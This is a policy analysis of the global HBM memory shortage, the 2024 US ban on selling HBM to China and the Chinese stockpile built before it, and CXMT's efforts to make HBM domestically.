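*Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* (Maruccia) reports that analysts quoted by Nikkei Asia estimated that supply would meet only about 60% of HBM demand by the end of 2027. It also reports that makers would have to raise output by 12% a year for two years to close the gap, while Counterpoint projected 7.5%. These numbers can't describe the same shortfall, because two years of growth at 7.5% instead of 12% would leave supply about 8% short, not 40%. The growth rates probably refer to memory production in general, not just HBM. Because demand also depends on price, the 60% figure is best read as a sign that analysts expect a large gap.

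SK Hynix went further in October 2026, saying that demand would exceed supply through 2030 because the most advanced processes are difficult and new fabs take a long time to build. A year earlier it had expected the shortage to last through 2027. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that on its earnings call the company also described its DRAM and HBM as "effectively sold out" through 2029. That description includes volumes still under negotiation, and signed long-term contracts cover a little more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK Hynix knows its order book better than anyone outside the company, but it also benefits if customers expect a long shortage while it negotiates five-year contracts with them.

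The shortage could turn into a glut. Shih expects this boom to end like earlier ones, but with "bigger amplitude", and the table shows much of the new capacity arriving at about the same time, from late 2027 through 2028. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that investors were already worrying about oversupply in July 2026. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that by late October SK Hynix's shares had fallen just over 50% from their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared a slowdown in AI spending. Hoarding can also make orders exceed real need in a shortage, and CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* describes hoarding by everyone from street traders to large manufacturers.

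Since the last crash, memory makers have signed long contracts that commit buyers to future purchases, often with a price floor, and they can now leave cleanrooms empty if orders weaken. Both changes may soften a downturn, though customers in trouble often try to renegotiate their contracts.

The shortage will very probably last through 2027, since few new fabs can reach volume production before then. What happens from 2028 depends mainly on how much AI companies spend, which neither side can forecast well. Whether the shortage continues affects how easily governments can maintain a control. A maker that loses one country's customers during a shortage can sell the same stacks to others, but in a glut it would have unsold stock and much more reason to lobby against the rule.

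### How buyers adapted

Buyers first sought longer supply contracts. They had often bought memory on one-year agreements, but by October 2026 SK Hynix had long-term contracts with 14 major customers, typically for five years. The contracts set a price range. Hwang told Herald Business that SK Hynix gained less than its competitors from the rise in DRAM prices because it had signed contracts early, when prices were lower (*Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share*, 2026).

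Contracts for memory determine which buyers go short, but they do not increase the supply, at least until the makers use them to finance new fabs. CSIS expects large technology firms to get the memory they need, while smaller companies, universities and even governments face higher prices and less access to computing power.

Chip designers can also use less memory in each chip. Nvidia had planned to use 12-layer stacks of HBM4E, an improved HBM4, in its Rubin Ultra chip. In the third quarter of 2026 it began to consider 8-layer stacks and ordinary HBM4 as well, according to TrendForce. With shorter stacks, designers can make more chips from the same supply of DRAM dies. For example, 1,200 dies are enough for 100 stacks of 12 layers or 150 stacks of 8. Shorter stacks also have a higher yield. If 98% of layers succeed, about 78 of the taller stacks will work, compared with about 128 of the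 shorter ones, an increase of 63%.

Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra with 1 terabyte of HBM but has tested versions with 192 or 256 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, which cites The Information. Part of the reduction may be due not to the memory shortage but to Nvidia's earlier decision, also reported, to cut the number of logic dies from four to two. Even so, these versions would have less memory than the existing Rubin, which has 288 gigabytes.

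The same thing happened with ordinary memory. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026) reports that Nvidia halved the low-power DRAM on its Vera Rubin modules to ship more of them. 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：NVIDIA下調Vera CPU搭載容量* reports that the three makers' plans for 2027 covered only about 60% of what Nvidia wanted.

These changes make it harder to judge a control on HBM by counting chips. A shortage may lead to worse chips instead of fewer, and a total in H100-equivalents would not show this, because that unit measures computing power, not memory.

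### Converting ordinary DRAM lines

HBM supply can grow before new fabs open, although policy arguments sometimes treat it as fixed until then. The total supply of DRAM wafers is nearly fixed over that period, but makers can decide how many of those wafers become HBM. All three makers have moved capacity from ordinary DRAM to HBM, and SK Hynix has committed most of its advanced DRAM lines to it.

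Memory makers had plenty of other DRAM capacity that they could move to HBM. In October 2025 OpenAI asked for memory for Stargate, its data centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. SK Hynix said the request was more than twice the world's HBM capacity in wafers, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). CSIS puts OpenAI's agreements at up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, roughly 40% of world DRAM output. If both figures describe the same request, HBM was using less than a fifth of the world's DRAM wafers.

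If HBM's share of wafers was exactly a fifth, moving a tenth of the remaining wafers to HBM would raise the number of HBM wafers by 40% without any new fabs. HBM output could therefore keep growing for years after a ban on building fabs.

How quickly makers can convert a line is less clear. Converting one line should be much faster than building a fab, since it needs only extra tools. But an abstract published by the industry association SEMI for a talk by Mike Howard, a memory analyst at TechInsights, lists line conversions among the changes that take several years. Both can be true if makers can convert a single line quickly but the industry has to wait for tools and packaging capacity to convert many.

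Converting DRAM lines to HBM also gets more expensive as more lines are converted. HBM stores fewer bits on each wafer, so each converted line makes ordinary DRAM scarcer and raises its price. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) reports that by the second quarter of 2026 HBM was selling at almost the same price as ordinary DRAM. At equal prices per bit, a maker would earn more from a wafer of ordinary DRAM, and some might convert lines back when their HBM contracts allowed it. SK Hynix expects higher HBM prices in 2027 to narrow the gap in earnings per wafer.

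Conversion also faces political resistance. In June 2026 US trade associations representing carmakers, medical device makers, retailers and others asked the Trump administration to deal with the shortage. Apple has argued for permission to buy Chinese memory for some products. A government that wanted more HBM for its own AI companies could probably get it by encouraging conversion, but makers of phones and cars would object.

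Until about 2028, making more HBM mostly means making less ordinary DRAM. A control that aims to limit HBM everywhere would therefore have to cover the conversion of existing lines as well as new fabs. Inspectors could look for the additional tools and packaging lines that conversion requires, since a wafer of ordinary DRAM can't be used as HBM until its chips are stacked.

### Few firms and few plants

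HBM is easier to regulate than most products because so few companies make it. Gray reports in *Korea's Stock Market Crashed $1 Trillion* that Samsung and SK Hynix together held 83% of the market in the second quarter of 2026. Micron held nearly all the rest. South Korea and the United States could therefore cover almost the whole industry by regulating three companies. Those companies would struggle to avoid the rules by moving, because fabs take so long to build. Without South Korea's cooperation, the United States would find this harder and would need to apply enough pressure through American tools and technology.

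The same concentration means that a fire, earthquake, power failure or war could cut off supply for everyone. In September 2013 a fire at SK Hynix's fab in Wuxi, China, interrupted production, and DRAM prices jumped worldwide. That fab made ordinary DRAM, which had more suppliers than HBM has now. Business disputes are also a risk. HBM shipments could have stopped when the toolmaker Hanmi withdrew its engineers from SK Hynix during a dispute.

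Financial shocks appear less dangerous in the short run. SK Hynix's shares fell 38% between 22 June and 16 July 2026, but its DRAM shipments rose by about 10% in the third quarter. A long fall in share prices could still discourage companies from building the next round of fabs.

If a major HBM fab were lost, its owner would need about three years to replace it, assuming the work followed M15X's schedule. Competitors could convert DRAM lines in the meantime, but customers would have to approve any stacks they had not already tested. A government using HBM controls to stay ahead of a rival would suffer more from the loss than the rival would, because the rival would already be getting little HBM from these plants.

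## The December 2024 US ban on selling HBM to China

In December 2024, before the shortage began, the United States tried to cut off China's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by restricting sales from the three companies that make nearly all of it. It gave them 29 days to comply. One research firm estimates that Samsung shipped China enough memory in that time for about 875,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chips, which is more AI chips than Huawei made in all of 2025.

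The US rules of 2022 and 2023 restricted AI processors and chipmaking machines, but Chinese firms could still buy HBM in very large volumes, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the US Commerce Department, extended the controls to HBM in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS wrote that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM, and that it wanted to slow China's attempts to make such chips at home.

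The aim was therefore to deny chips to a rival, not to reduce the world's supply of HBM.

### Which memory the rule covers

BIS defined the controlled memory by bandwidth density, the gigabytes a stack can move each second divided by its area in square millimetres. Selling China any stack with a density above 2 requires a licence. A 100-square-millimetre stack, for example, would need a licence if it moved more than 200 gigabytes per second. BIS chose density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have let chip designers switch to a larger number of smaller stacks.

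Every HBM stack in production at the time had a density above 2, so the licence requirement covers all generations. BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* exempts stacks below 3.3 if the sale meets certain conditions. The seller must be headquartered in the United States or an allied country, sell directly to the company that designed the chip, and ship straight to the plant that will package it. Distributors may not take part. The finished product generally has to stay below the performance limits for AI chips. Unless a US or allied company runs the packaging plant, the finished chips must go back to the seller, which must check that they contain as many stacks as it sent.

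The table combines these limits with the analysis that CSIS cites of where each generation falls.

| Bandwidth density | Generations | Sales to Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | None in production in December 2024 | Not covered by the HBM control |
| Above 2 and below 3.3 | HBM2 | Licence needed, unless the sale meets the conditions of the exception |
| 3.3 or more | HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E, HBM4 | Licence needed, and BIS expects to refuse it |

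Secondary accounts describe the threshold differently. CSIS says the countrywide ban starts at 3.3 and treats HBM2 as allowed with checks, while Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* describes an effective ban on HBM2E and above. Both are right about the practical result, although the licence requirement starts at 2.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, says the controls cover anything more advanced than HBM2E. That would leave HBM2E itself uncontrolled, which the rule's text does not support. HBM2E's status matters because Huawei's Ascend 910B used Samsung's HBM2E, according to Rhodium Group. The exception excludes advanced AI chips, so a Chinese company needs a licence to import any generation of HBM for such a chip.

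The ban also applies to Chinese companies' operations abroad. For example, CSIS notes that Huawei can't buy HBM through a subsidiary in Vietnam. BIS treats foreign companies operating in China much more leniently, reviewing their applications with a presumption of approval. A temporary licence, which BIS set to expire on 31 December 2026, also lets foreign-owned plants in China keep assembling and testing products with HBM for customers outside China. HBM inside a finished AI chip falls under the separate limits on that chip.

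### How US law reaches memory made in Korea

Samsung and SK Hynix are South Korean companies, and the US government would not ordinarily regulate sales from South Korea to China. It claims authority over these sales through foreign direct product rules, which apply to foreign goods because of the technology used to make them. In 2020, it used this approach to stop TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed.

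BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* contains the version for AI chips. It has two conditions:

1. The item is on a specified list, and either the plant that made it or a piece of equipment essential to making it came from US technology or software. Testing equipment counts.
2. The seller knows that the item is going to a restricted country, or to a company with its headquarters in China or certain other countries.

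BIS added HBM to the list entry that already covered AI processors, so it did not need a new foreign direct product rule for memory.

Memory makers would find it very hard to avoid the first condition. CSIS notes that Samsung and SK Hynix use American equipment to make all their chips. In the same document, BIS concluded from supply chain data that one can presume any integrated circuit was made with at least one qualifying US tool. A stack that Samsung makes in Korea and sells to a Chinese company therefore needs an American licence, even if it never passes through the United States.

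The HBM requirement exempts no country, so South Korea can't take over the licensing by adopting similar rules of its own. In the same document, BIS exempted 33 countries from its controls on chipmaking machines, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea, and left room to exempt others that adopt equivalent controls.

### The timetable

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About March 2024 | US officials begin signalling that HBM controls are coming |
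| 2 December 2024 | BIS announces the rule, which formally takes effect |
| 31 December 2024 | Companies must comply with the HBM controls |
| 6 January 2025 | Goods must be on their way by this date to qualify for late delivery |
| 3 February 2025 | Last day for those late deliveries |

The first date comes from AI Frontiers, which says there were signs of the ban for nine months before the announcement. Rhodium Group wrote in December 2024 that Huawei, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers had reportedly been stockpiling HBM since early that year, and it predicted a "furious rush" during the grace period.

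US law did not require a grace period. BIS says the Export Control Reform Act allows it to impose such changes without prior notice or public comment. Some parts of the same document, such as new guidance on recognising suspicious orders, applied from 2 December. BIS said it staggered the dates to give companies time to classify their products and prepare. The delay was not meant to let anyone object first, since BIS accepted public comments until 31 January 2025, a month after companies had to start complying with the HBM controls.

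### The stockpile

Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Samsung supplied 7 million of those in the month between the ban's announcement and its compliance date.

An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for 1.625 million chips. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's output in 2025 at 805,000 Ascend chips, or about 67,000 a month.

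| | Stacks | Ascend 910C chips | Months of Huawei's 2025 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped by Samsung in the last month | 7 million | 875,000 | 13 |
| All other foreign HBM | 6 million | 750,000 | 11 |
| Total | 13 million | 1,625,000 | 24 |

On these figures, each day of the grace period gave Huawei almost two weeks of production.

AI Frontiers gives the same total of 13 million stacks but divides it differently. It says Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million from Samsung before the last month and 7 million during it, which leaves none from other suppliers. Yet it also says Huawei uses some stockpiled memory from SK Hynix, which fits the division by Patel and colleagues better. The two accounts probably rest on the same estimate, so their agreement is only weak evidence for the total.

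The 24-month estimate depends on some simplifications, such as ignoring chips lost in packaging. AI Frontiers assumes that 70% of packaged chips work when it estimates what China could make from domestic HBM. At that yield, the stockpile would make about 1.1 million working chips, or 17 months of output. But the memory would last longer if the older 910B needs fewer stacks, since about 150,000 of the chips Huawei made in 2025 were not 910Cs.

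The 24 months also do not start on the day of the ban. Some of the 13 million stacks had probably gone into chips that Huawei sold in 2024, and other Chinese companies held some of the rest. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run short by the end of 2025.

Samsung could ship so much in a month because it had spare memory. It had not yet won over the main Western buyers, and Patel and colleagues write that it sold instead to Chinese customers, who passed the stacks on to Huawei. Memory takes months to make, so nearly everything Samsung shipped in December must have been finished, or well into production, before the announcement. The size of the rush therefore depended on inventory as well as advance notice. A similar announcement during the shortage of late 2026 would probably set off a smaller rush, though Chinese buyers might try to outbid others for the available supply.

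Stockpiled HBM also becomes outdated. Rhodium Group called stockpiling a short-term fix because Nvidia was already using HBM3E in its chips and HBM4 was on the way. Huawei could keep making chips with stored memory, but that memory would fall further behind what Nvidia was using.

In trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues. This is the best sign that the ban constrained China, since a government with plenty of HBM would be unlikely to choose that request. The ban therefore seems to have worked, but only after a delay that the US government had prolonged.

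### Whether to give notice

This stockpile is a strong example for people who want export controls issued without warning. AI Frontiers argues that future rules should come with as little notice as possible. It accepts that this makes allies harder to win over, but thinks speed matters more than their full approval. Patel and colleagues also blame the size of the stockpile on months of signals from the government and the press.

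The opposing view is that a rule issued without consulting allies won't keep the restricted goods out of China. According to CSIS, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said five days after the announcement that she had to make sure China couldn't buy the same goods from Japan, Korea or Europe, and that "we have to work with them". Rhodium Group also thought the success of the whole package depended on partner countries' cooperation.

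Experience with chipmaking machines supports this view. When the United States restricts a tool, Japan and the Netherlands often take six months to follow, or never do, according to Patel and colleagues. Meanwhile, Chinese firms rush to order years' worth of equipment, and Japanese suppliers charge extra to fill the orders quickly. The United States can therefore cause stockpiling when it acts alone too, with the sales going to companies its rule doesn't cover.

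That argument is weaker for memory. The three main HBM makers are Korean or American, so China could not turn to a Japanese or Dutch supplier, and the American rule binds the Korean firms whether or not South Korea agrees. Negotiations that had little to do with HBM may even have delayed the control, because BIS issued it together with the rules on chipmaking machines, where Japanese and Dutch cooperation mattered a great deal. BIS could perhaps have issued a separate rule on memory months earlier, though with some diplomatic friction.

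Separating the talks before a rule from the grace period after it resolves much of the disagreement. Allies may need months of talks, which are likely to leak because they involve several governments and their companies. But once the text is public, another 29 days do nothing to win an ally's support. Patel and colleagues estimate that more than half of the stockpile arrived in those 29 days. BIS could have consulted for just as long and still required compliance on 2 December, exempting only goods already in transit.

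That would probably have kept fewer than 7 million stacks out of China. Buyers who expected no grace period would have bought more in the autumn, when Samsung presumably already had much of the memory in stock. But they would have had to commit money before knowing what the rule would cover, so some might have held back.

The case for a grace period is weak for HBM, where three large companies had to check their own products against a single number. Companies have a fair case when rules affect thousands of products and suppliers, because export rules are complicated and a sudden ban can strand goods or scare firms away from lawful sales.

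Even a ban without notice would have needed enforcement. Some of Samsung's memory kept reaching China inside other products after the rule took effect. Patel and colleagues believe this route has since closed, because the revenues of the firms involved returned to normal, and AI Frontiers repeats their judgement. The revenues are reasonable evidence about those firms but weak evidence about any others. Patel and colleagues allow that other sources may exist, and AI Frontiers describes further diversion as likely.

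### Why South Korea matters most for memory

For most other parts of an AI chip's supply, the US government can act mainly through American companies or through governments other than South Korea's, such as the Dutch government for lithography machines. But Micron is the only large American maker of HBM, and the two Korean companies have most of the market.

The trade with China was even more concentrated. Samsung directly supplied about 88% of the foreign stacks that Patel and colleagues counted. Tsai wrote in Digitimes that SK Hynix had much less to lose from the ban. Keeping HBM out of China in 2024 therefore depended mostly on what Samsung did, and South Korea's government was best placed to watch the company.

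Even with legal jurisdiction, the US depends on South Korea to help enforce the ban. CSIS notes that BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports and relies heavily on companies to police themselves. South Korean authorities can inspect shipments, question managers and compare customs records far more easily than officials in Washington. AI Frontiers has proposed strengthening US enforcement through measures including a 60% increase in BIS's budget and rewards for people who report smuggling. These would help, but investigators would still need evidence from Korea.

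The United States would also find it hard to use its full legal powers against a Korean memory maker. It could cut Samsung off from American tools, but that would reduce the supply of HBM to Nvidia and other American companies as well as to China. Fines are a more credible threat because they would leave the fabs running.

Seoul has reason not to adopt its own ban, because China can retaliate against Korean companies. Rhodium Group saw Beijing already using retaliation in late 2024 to discourage US partner countries from adopting matching controls. CSIS suggested that South Korea might be content to stay under the American rules on chipmaking machines and adopt none of its own, since this could lower the perceived risk of retaliation. The same reasoning applies to memory. Samsung would then have to obey the American ban, but the Korean government would have little reason to look hard for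 violations.

The ban needs more policing when HBM makers have few other customers. In late 2024, Samsung had HBM that the main Western buyers did not want, and China was its best outlet. The shortage has since given Samsung plenty of other customers, but a glut would make Chinese buyers attractive again, and the US would then need more help from South Korea to enforce the ban.

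## CXMT's attempt to make HBM in China

The US ban on selling HBM to China will matter much less once a Chinese company can make enough of it. The most likely candidate is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of ordinary DRAM. By late 2026 CXMT was making small amounts of HBM3E, most of which did not work. SK Hynix had begun producing HBM3E in volume in March 2024.

Other Chinese firms are further behind or harder to assess. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), XMC of Wuhan has been building a small HBM line since early 2024 but has no confirmed output. Huawei sells AI chips with HBM it designed itself but does not say who makes the memory.

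### Ten years of state money, then a boom

Zhu Yiming, an engineer who had worked in Silicon Valley, and the city government of Hefei started CXMT in 2016. They had no DRAM technology of their own, and *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) describes how they got it. CXMT licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, the German memory maker that failed in 2009, and its leaders have said they also obtained 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. It hired a former Qimonda vice president who knew which of Qimonda's designs would work in volume production, and recruited heavily in South Korea and Taiwan. Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT.

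Hefei's investment funds provided 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for CXMT's first phase and kept their shares as its losses grew. The company made its first annual profit in 2025, after accumulating a deficit of about 36.65 billion yuan (more than $5 billion).

During those years CXMT became the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. Its capacity grew from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, according to a DigiTimes report cited by CSIS. It now runs two fabs in Hefei and one in Beijing, each able to process about 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware. Wang and colleagues expect a higher total of 350,000 by the end of 2026, not far below their estimate of 385,000 for Micron. CXMT is also building fabs in Shanghai and Hefei and negotiating funding for a second one in Beijing. Together these fabs could raise its total capacity above 600,000 wafers a month. The Shanghai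 fab should reach volume production in 2027.

The global memory shortage has made CXMT highly profitable. Its net profit for the first nine months of 2026 was 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion), compared with a loss of 5.3 billion yuan a year earlier. The gain came mainly from higher prices, not better technology. Wang and colleagues report that CXMT's average prices rose by 63%, 68% and 57% in three successive quarters up to early 2026, more than quadrupling overall. Shipments grew by 11% in the last of those quarters. CXMT still spends over 30% more than the three leaders to make each bit of DDR5, the current standard for ordinary DRAM. In 2023, when prices were low, its production costs were more than twice its revenue.

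CXMT listed its shares in Shanghai on 27 July 2026. It raised 66.6 billion yuan according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026), but 57.9 billion according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. Both are probably right, because the larger figure is 15% above the smaller one and companies often keep an option to sell 15% more shares in a listing. Either sum is about twice the 29.5 billion yuan of spending that CXMT had described in its prospectus. That spending plan covered production lines and DRAM research and did not mention HBM.

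### Announced dates and what happened

| Step | Expected date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | Mass production in 2026 | Reports of mass production in August 2024 |
| HBM3 | Mass production in 2026 | Samples to Huawei, but supply still unstable in June 2026 |
| HBM3E | Development finished in 2027 | Risk production by about September 2026, limited output due by the end of the year |
| HBM packaging plant in Shanghai | End of 2025 | Now due at the end of 2026 |

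CXMT seems to have started making HBM2 about two years early. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* reported this in 2024, citing DigiTimes, but the yield was unknown. "Mass production" was probably an overstatement, since Wang and colleagues estimate that even at the end of 2025, CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM of any kind.

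The other expected dates come from Tsai. Wang's *Mapping China's HBM Advances* gives the same years for HBM3 and HBM3E. In January 2026, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributed delays in HBM3 to technical barriers and to Chinese requirements to use domestic suppliers. In June, Wang and colleagues thought that CXMT was still struggling to supply 8-layer stacks, and struggling more with 12-layer ones. They saw a growing chance that CXMT would skip HBM3, because customers wanted something more competitive for 2027.

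CXMT then moved to HBM3E sooner than expected. It began risk production, before its process was fully qualified, and sent samples to chip designers including Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. On 28 October, Reuters cited two people familiar with the plans in reporting that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months (The Standard, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*). Its yield was 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One of the sources said its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests.

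CXMT calls this memory HBM3E, which would put the company ahead of schedule, but judging by its performance, CXMT may be about to deliver small quantities of the previous generation, HBM3, which it had planned for 2026.

Later reports do not contradict this. In mid-November Laila Khawaja of Gavekal Technologies told The Korea Times that CXMT could not yet mass-produce HBM profitably. On 1 December eTeknix's *CXMT Begins Mass Production of 32 GB DDR5 Memory* reported progress on high-capacity server memory, which is ordinary DRAM, not HBM.

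Estimates of CXMT's lag behind the leading HBM makers range from three to five years. CXMT plans to start production a little under three years after SK Hynix began volume production of HBM3E, but this gap understates the lag because CXMT would be making a small, low-yield run of slower memory, while SK Hynix was in full commercial production.

### What a low yield costs

Suppose a wafer holds 500 HBM dies and each stack needs eight. A perfect process would then make 62.5 stacks per wafer, ignoring the base die.

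| Overall yield | Usable stacks per wafer |
|---|---|
| 25% | 16 |
| 50% | 31 |
| 70% | 44 |

If CXMT raised its yield from 25% to 50%, it would get twice as many stacks from the same wafers. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have about 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026. Doubling the yield would then increase output by as much as adding another 30,000 wafers a month, nearly a third of the capacity of one of its existing fabs, without any more lithography machines.

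For 8-layer HBM3, Wang and colleagues assume that about 35% of the DRAM dies are good enough and that 70% of the stacks built from good dies work, which gives an overall yield of about 25%. On these numbers, perfect stacking would raise that only to 35%, whereas doubling the share of good dies would raise it to 49%. Most of the improvement would therefore have to come from the DRAM itself, even though Wang and colleagues call stacking the main obstacle.

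Stacking matters more as stacks get taller. A 70% success rate over eight layers means about 95.6% per layer. At that rate, only 59% of 12-layer stacks would work, and the overall yield would fall to about 20%, the bottom of the range Reuters reported for HBM3E.

Yields usually improve with practice, but CXMT has not mastered even its older processes. Khawaja estimates that the yield of CXMT's second-newest DRAM process is still below the 85 to 90% that is normal for a mature line. Daniel Kim, an analyst at Macquarie, estimates that CXMT gets only about 65% as much ordinary memory from each wafer as the leading makers do.

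Low yields won't stop CXMT from selling HBM. Chinese firms can pay several times the normal price for HBM through unofficial channels, according to The Standard, so they have reason to accept expensive domestic stacks. Giving up ordinary DRAM costs CXMT more than the low yields do. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of CXMT's HBM and earns a higher margin. The shortage that is funding CXMT's expansion therefore also gives it a commercial reason to avoid HBM.

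Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to overrule that commercial logic. They forecast that CXMT will assign 55,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, which would be 12% of the world's HBM wafers. If its yield were still 25% then and other makers' yields were 70%, CXMT would make about 5% of the world's usable stacks. With a 50% yield, it would make about 9%.

### How far DRAM can go without EUV

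CXMT can't buy EUV lithography machines, but this hurts a memory maker less than a logic chip maker. The industry names recent generations of DRAM 1x, 1y, 1z, 1α, 1β and 1γ, from oldest to newest. Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, points out that Micron got as far as 1β with older DUV machines, and uses EUV for only one layer of 1γ.

Micron did this with quadruple patterning. The fab prints a line, deposits material along both sides and removes the original line, which leaves two thinner ones. Repeating the process gives four lines for each one printed. Zakaria cites some estimates that EUV cuts the process steps for advanced DRAM by 20 to 30% and raises the yield by 3 to 5%.

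CXMT made most of its DRAM in 2026 on its fourth-generation process, which is roughly equivalent to the 1z node. Zakaria considers 1z good enough for HBM up to HBM3. If CXMT uses this process for its HBM3E, that could explain why those stacks perform like HBM3.

CXMT's fifth-generation DRAM process entered mass production in 2026 and gets at least 50% more dies from each wafer, according to the company. Wang and colleagues equate it with 1α, while eTeknix equates it with 1β. If eTeknix is right, CXMT has reached the last generation Micron made without EUV.

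Zakaria expects CXMT to stall at 1γ. A new cell layout called 4F², which could in theory shrink each memory cell by a third, might postpone that. CXMT has validated prototypes, but Nomura, a Japanese bank, expects the design to reach volume production only in 2027 or 2028. The leading makers disagree about its value, since Samsung is developing it too but Micron has left it out of its plans.

A second limit is the base die at the bottom of each stack, which routes data in and out. From HBM4 onwards, the best stacks have base dies made on an advanced logic process. China's leading foundry, SMIC, has struggled to get past 7 nanometres, and TSMC might refuse the work for political reasons. CXMT could instead make the base die on a DRAM process, as Micron did for HBM4, but would lose about 10% of the bandwidth. Zakaria concludes that CXMT can probably make an inferior HBM4 but will find HBM4E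 very difficult.

Samsung was already shipping HBM4E samples in July 2026, so the lack of EUV would keep Chinese memory behind the best available. But it would not prevent China from making HBM3E in large quantities, and HBM3E is good enough for many useful AI chips.

### Which tools CXMT can still get

US rules restrict sales of tools for making DRAM finer than 18 nanometres and of some tools for packaging HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. The table shows how the rules affect the main types of equipment.

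| Equipment | US and allied restrictions | Chinese alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | No sales to China | In research |
| Immersion DUV lithography | No sales of the best models | One firm has reportedly begun production |
| Etching deep holes in DRAM cells | Restrictions on advanced machines | AMEC and Naura |
| Etching holes for vertical connections | Restrictions on advanced machines | AMEC and Naura |
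| Bonding dies into stacks | None in late 2025 | Several firms developing or selling machines |
| Inspection and measurement | Restrictions on sales to advanced fabs | At a very early stage in 2024 |

The report of a Chinese DUV machine originally came from The Information and appears on a page from the Office of Senator Banks (2026). A manufacturer that has started making such a machine still has much work to do before it prints reliably all day.

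Etching looks like less of an obstacle. The vertical holes in an HBM die are 3 to 5 micrometres wide and less than 100 micrometres deep. AMEC, a Chinese toolmaker, advertises a machine that can etch holes 1 micrometre wide and several hundred micrometres deep. Zakaria warns that Chinese specifications may be exaggerated but doubts that etching will hold CXMT back.

CXMT mainly lacks experience and materials for bonding. Zakaria says the company is reportedly adopting MR-MUF, the resin-based method that SK Hynix uses, although Wang and colleagues consider this uncertain. SK Hynix spent years developing its resin with the Japanese firm Namics and has exclusive use of it, so CXMT would need to develop its own resin with another supplier and adjust its process to match.

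Stockpiled tools last much longer than stockpiled HBM. A chip designer can use an HBM stack only once, but a lithography machine can print wafers for many years if its owner has spare parts and people to maintain it. The number of tools a company stockpiles therefore limits how fast it can process wafers, rather than setting a date when production stops.

Chinese fabs have at least 340 DUV lithography machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, according to one estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). They also bought better machines. According to Rhodium Group, the average price of lithography machines imported into China rose by more than 200% between early 2022 and early 2024, while ASML's worldwide average price for non-EUV machines rose by about 20%.

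There seems to be no public estimate of how long CXMT's own stock of tools will last. Wang and colleagues expect the company to add 70,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2027 and 80,000 in 2028, so they evidently don't expect a lack of tools to stop its growth before 2029. But CXMT will meet part of its needs with new purchases, so the forecast is only indirect evidence of how long the stock will last.

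Maintenance is the weak point in any stockpile, and events in 2025 partly tested it. In January, the US tightened its rules to cover every process CXMT used. American toolmakers began withdrawing staff from its fabs the next month, according to TrendForce's *CXMT’s Rapid Expansions Impacted by US Export Controls* (2025). TrendForce predicted that CXMT's output would fall and that it would have difficulty selling DDR5 and LPDDR5X, a type of phone memory, but its capacity kept growing and it now sells fast versions of both. Its share of world DRAM revenue rose from 5% to 9% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

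CXMT might have grown even faster with American help, and suppliers from other countries may have kept their engineers at CXMT. But the episode is evidence against the idea that one country can quickly shut down a fab by withdrawing its technicians.

### Why CXMT is not on the Entity List

Companies on the US Entity List can't receive controlled American goods without a licence, which the government usually refuses. In December 2024 BIS added 140 organisations to the list, including most of China's important toolmakers, but left out CXMT.

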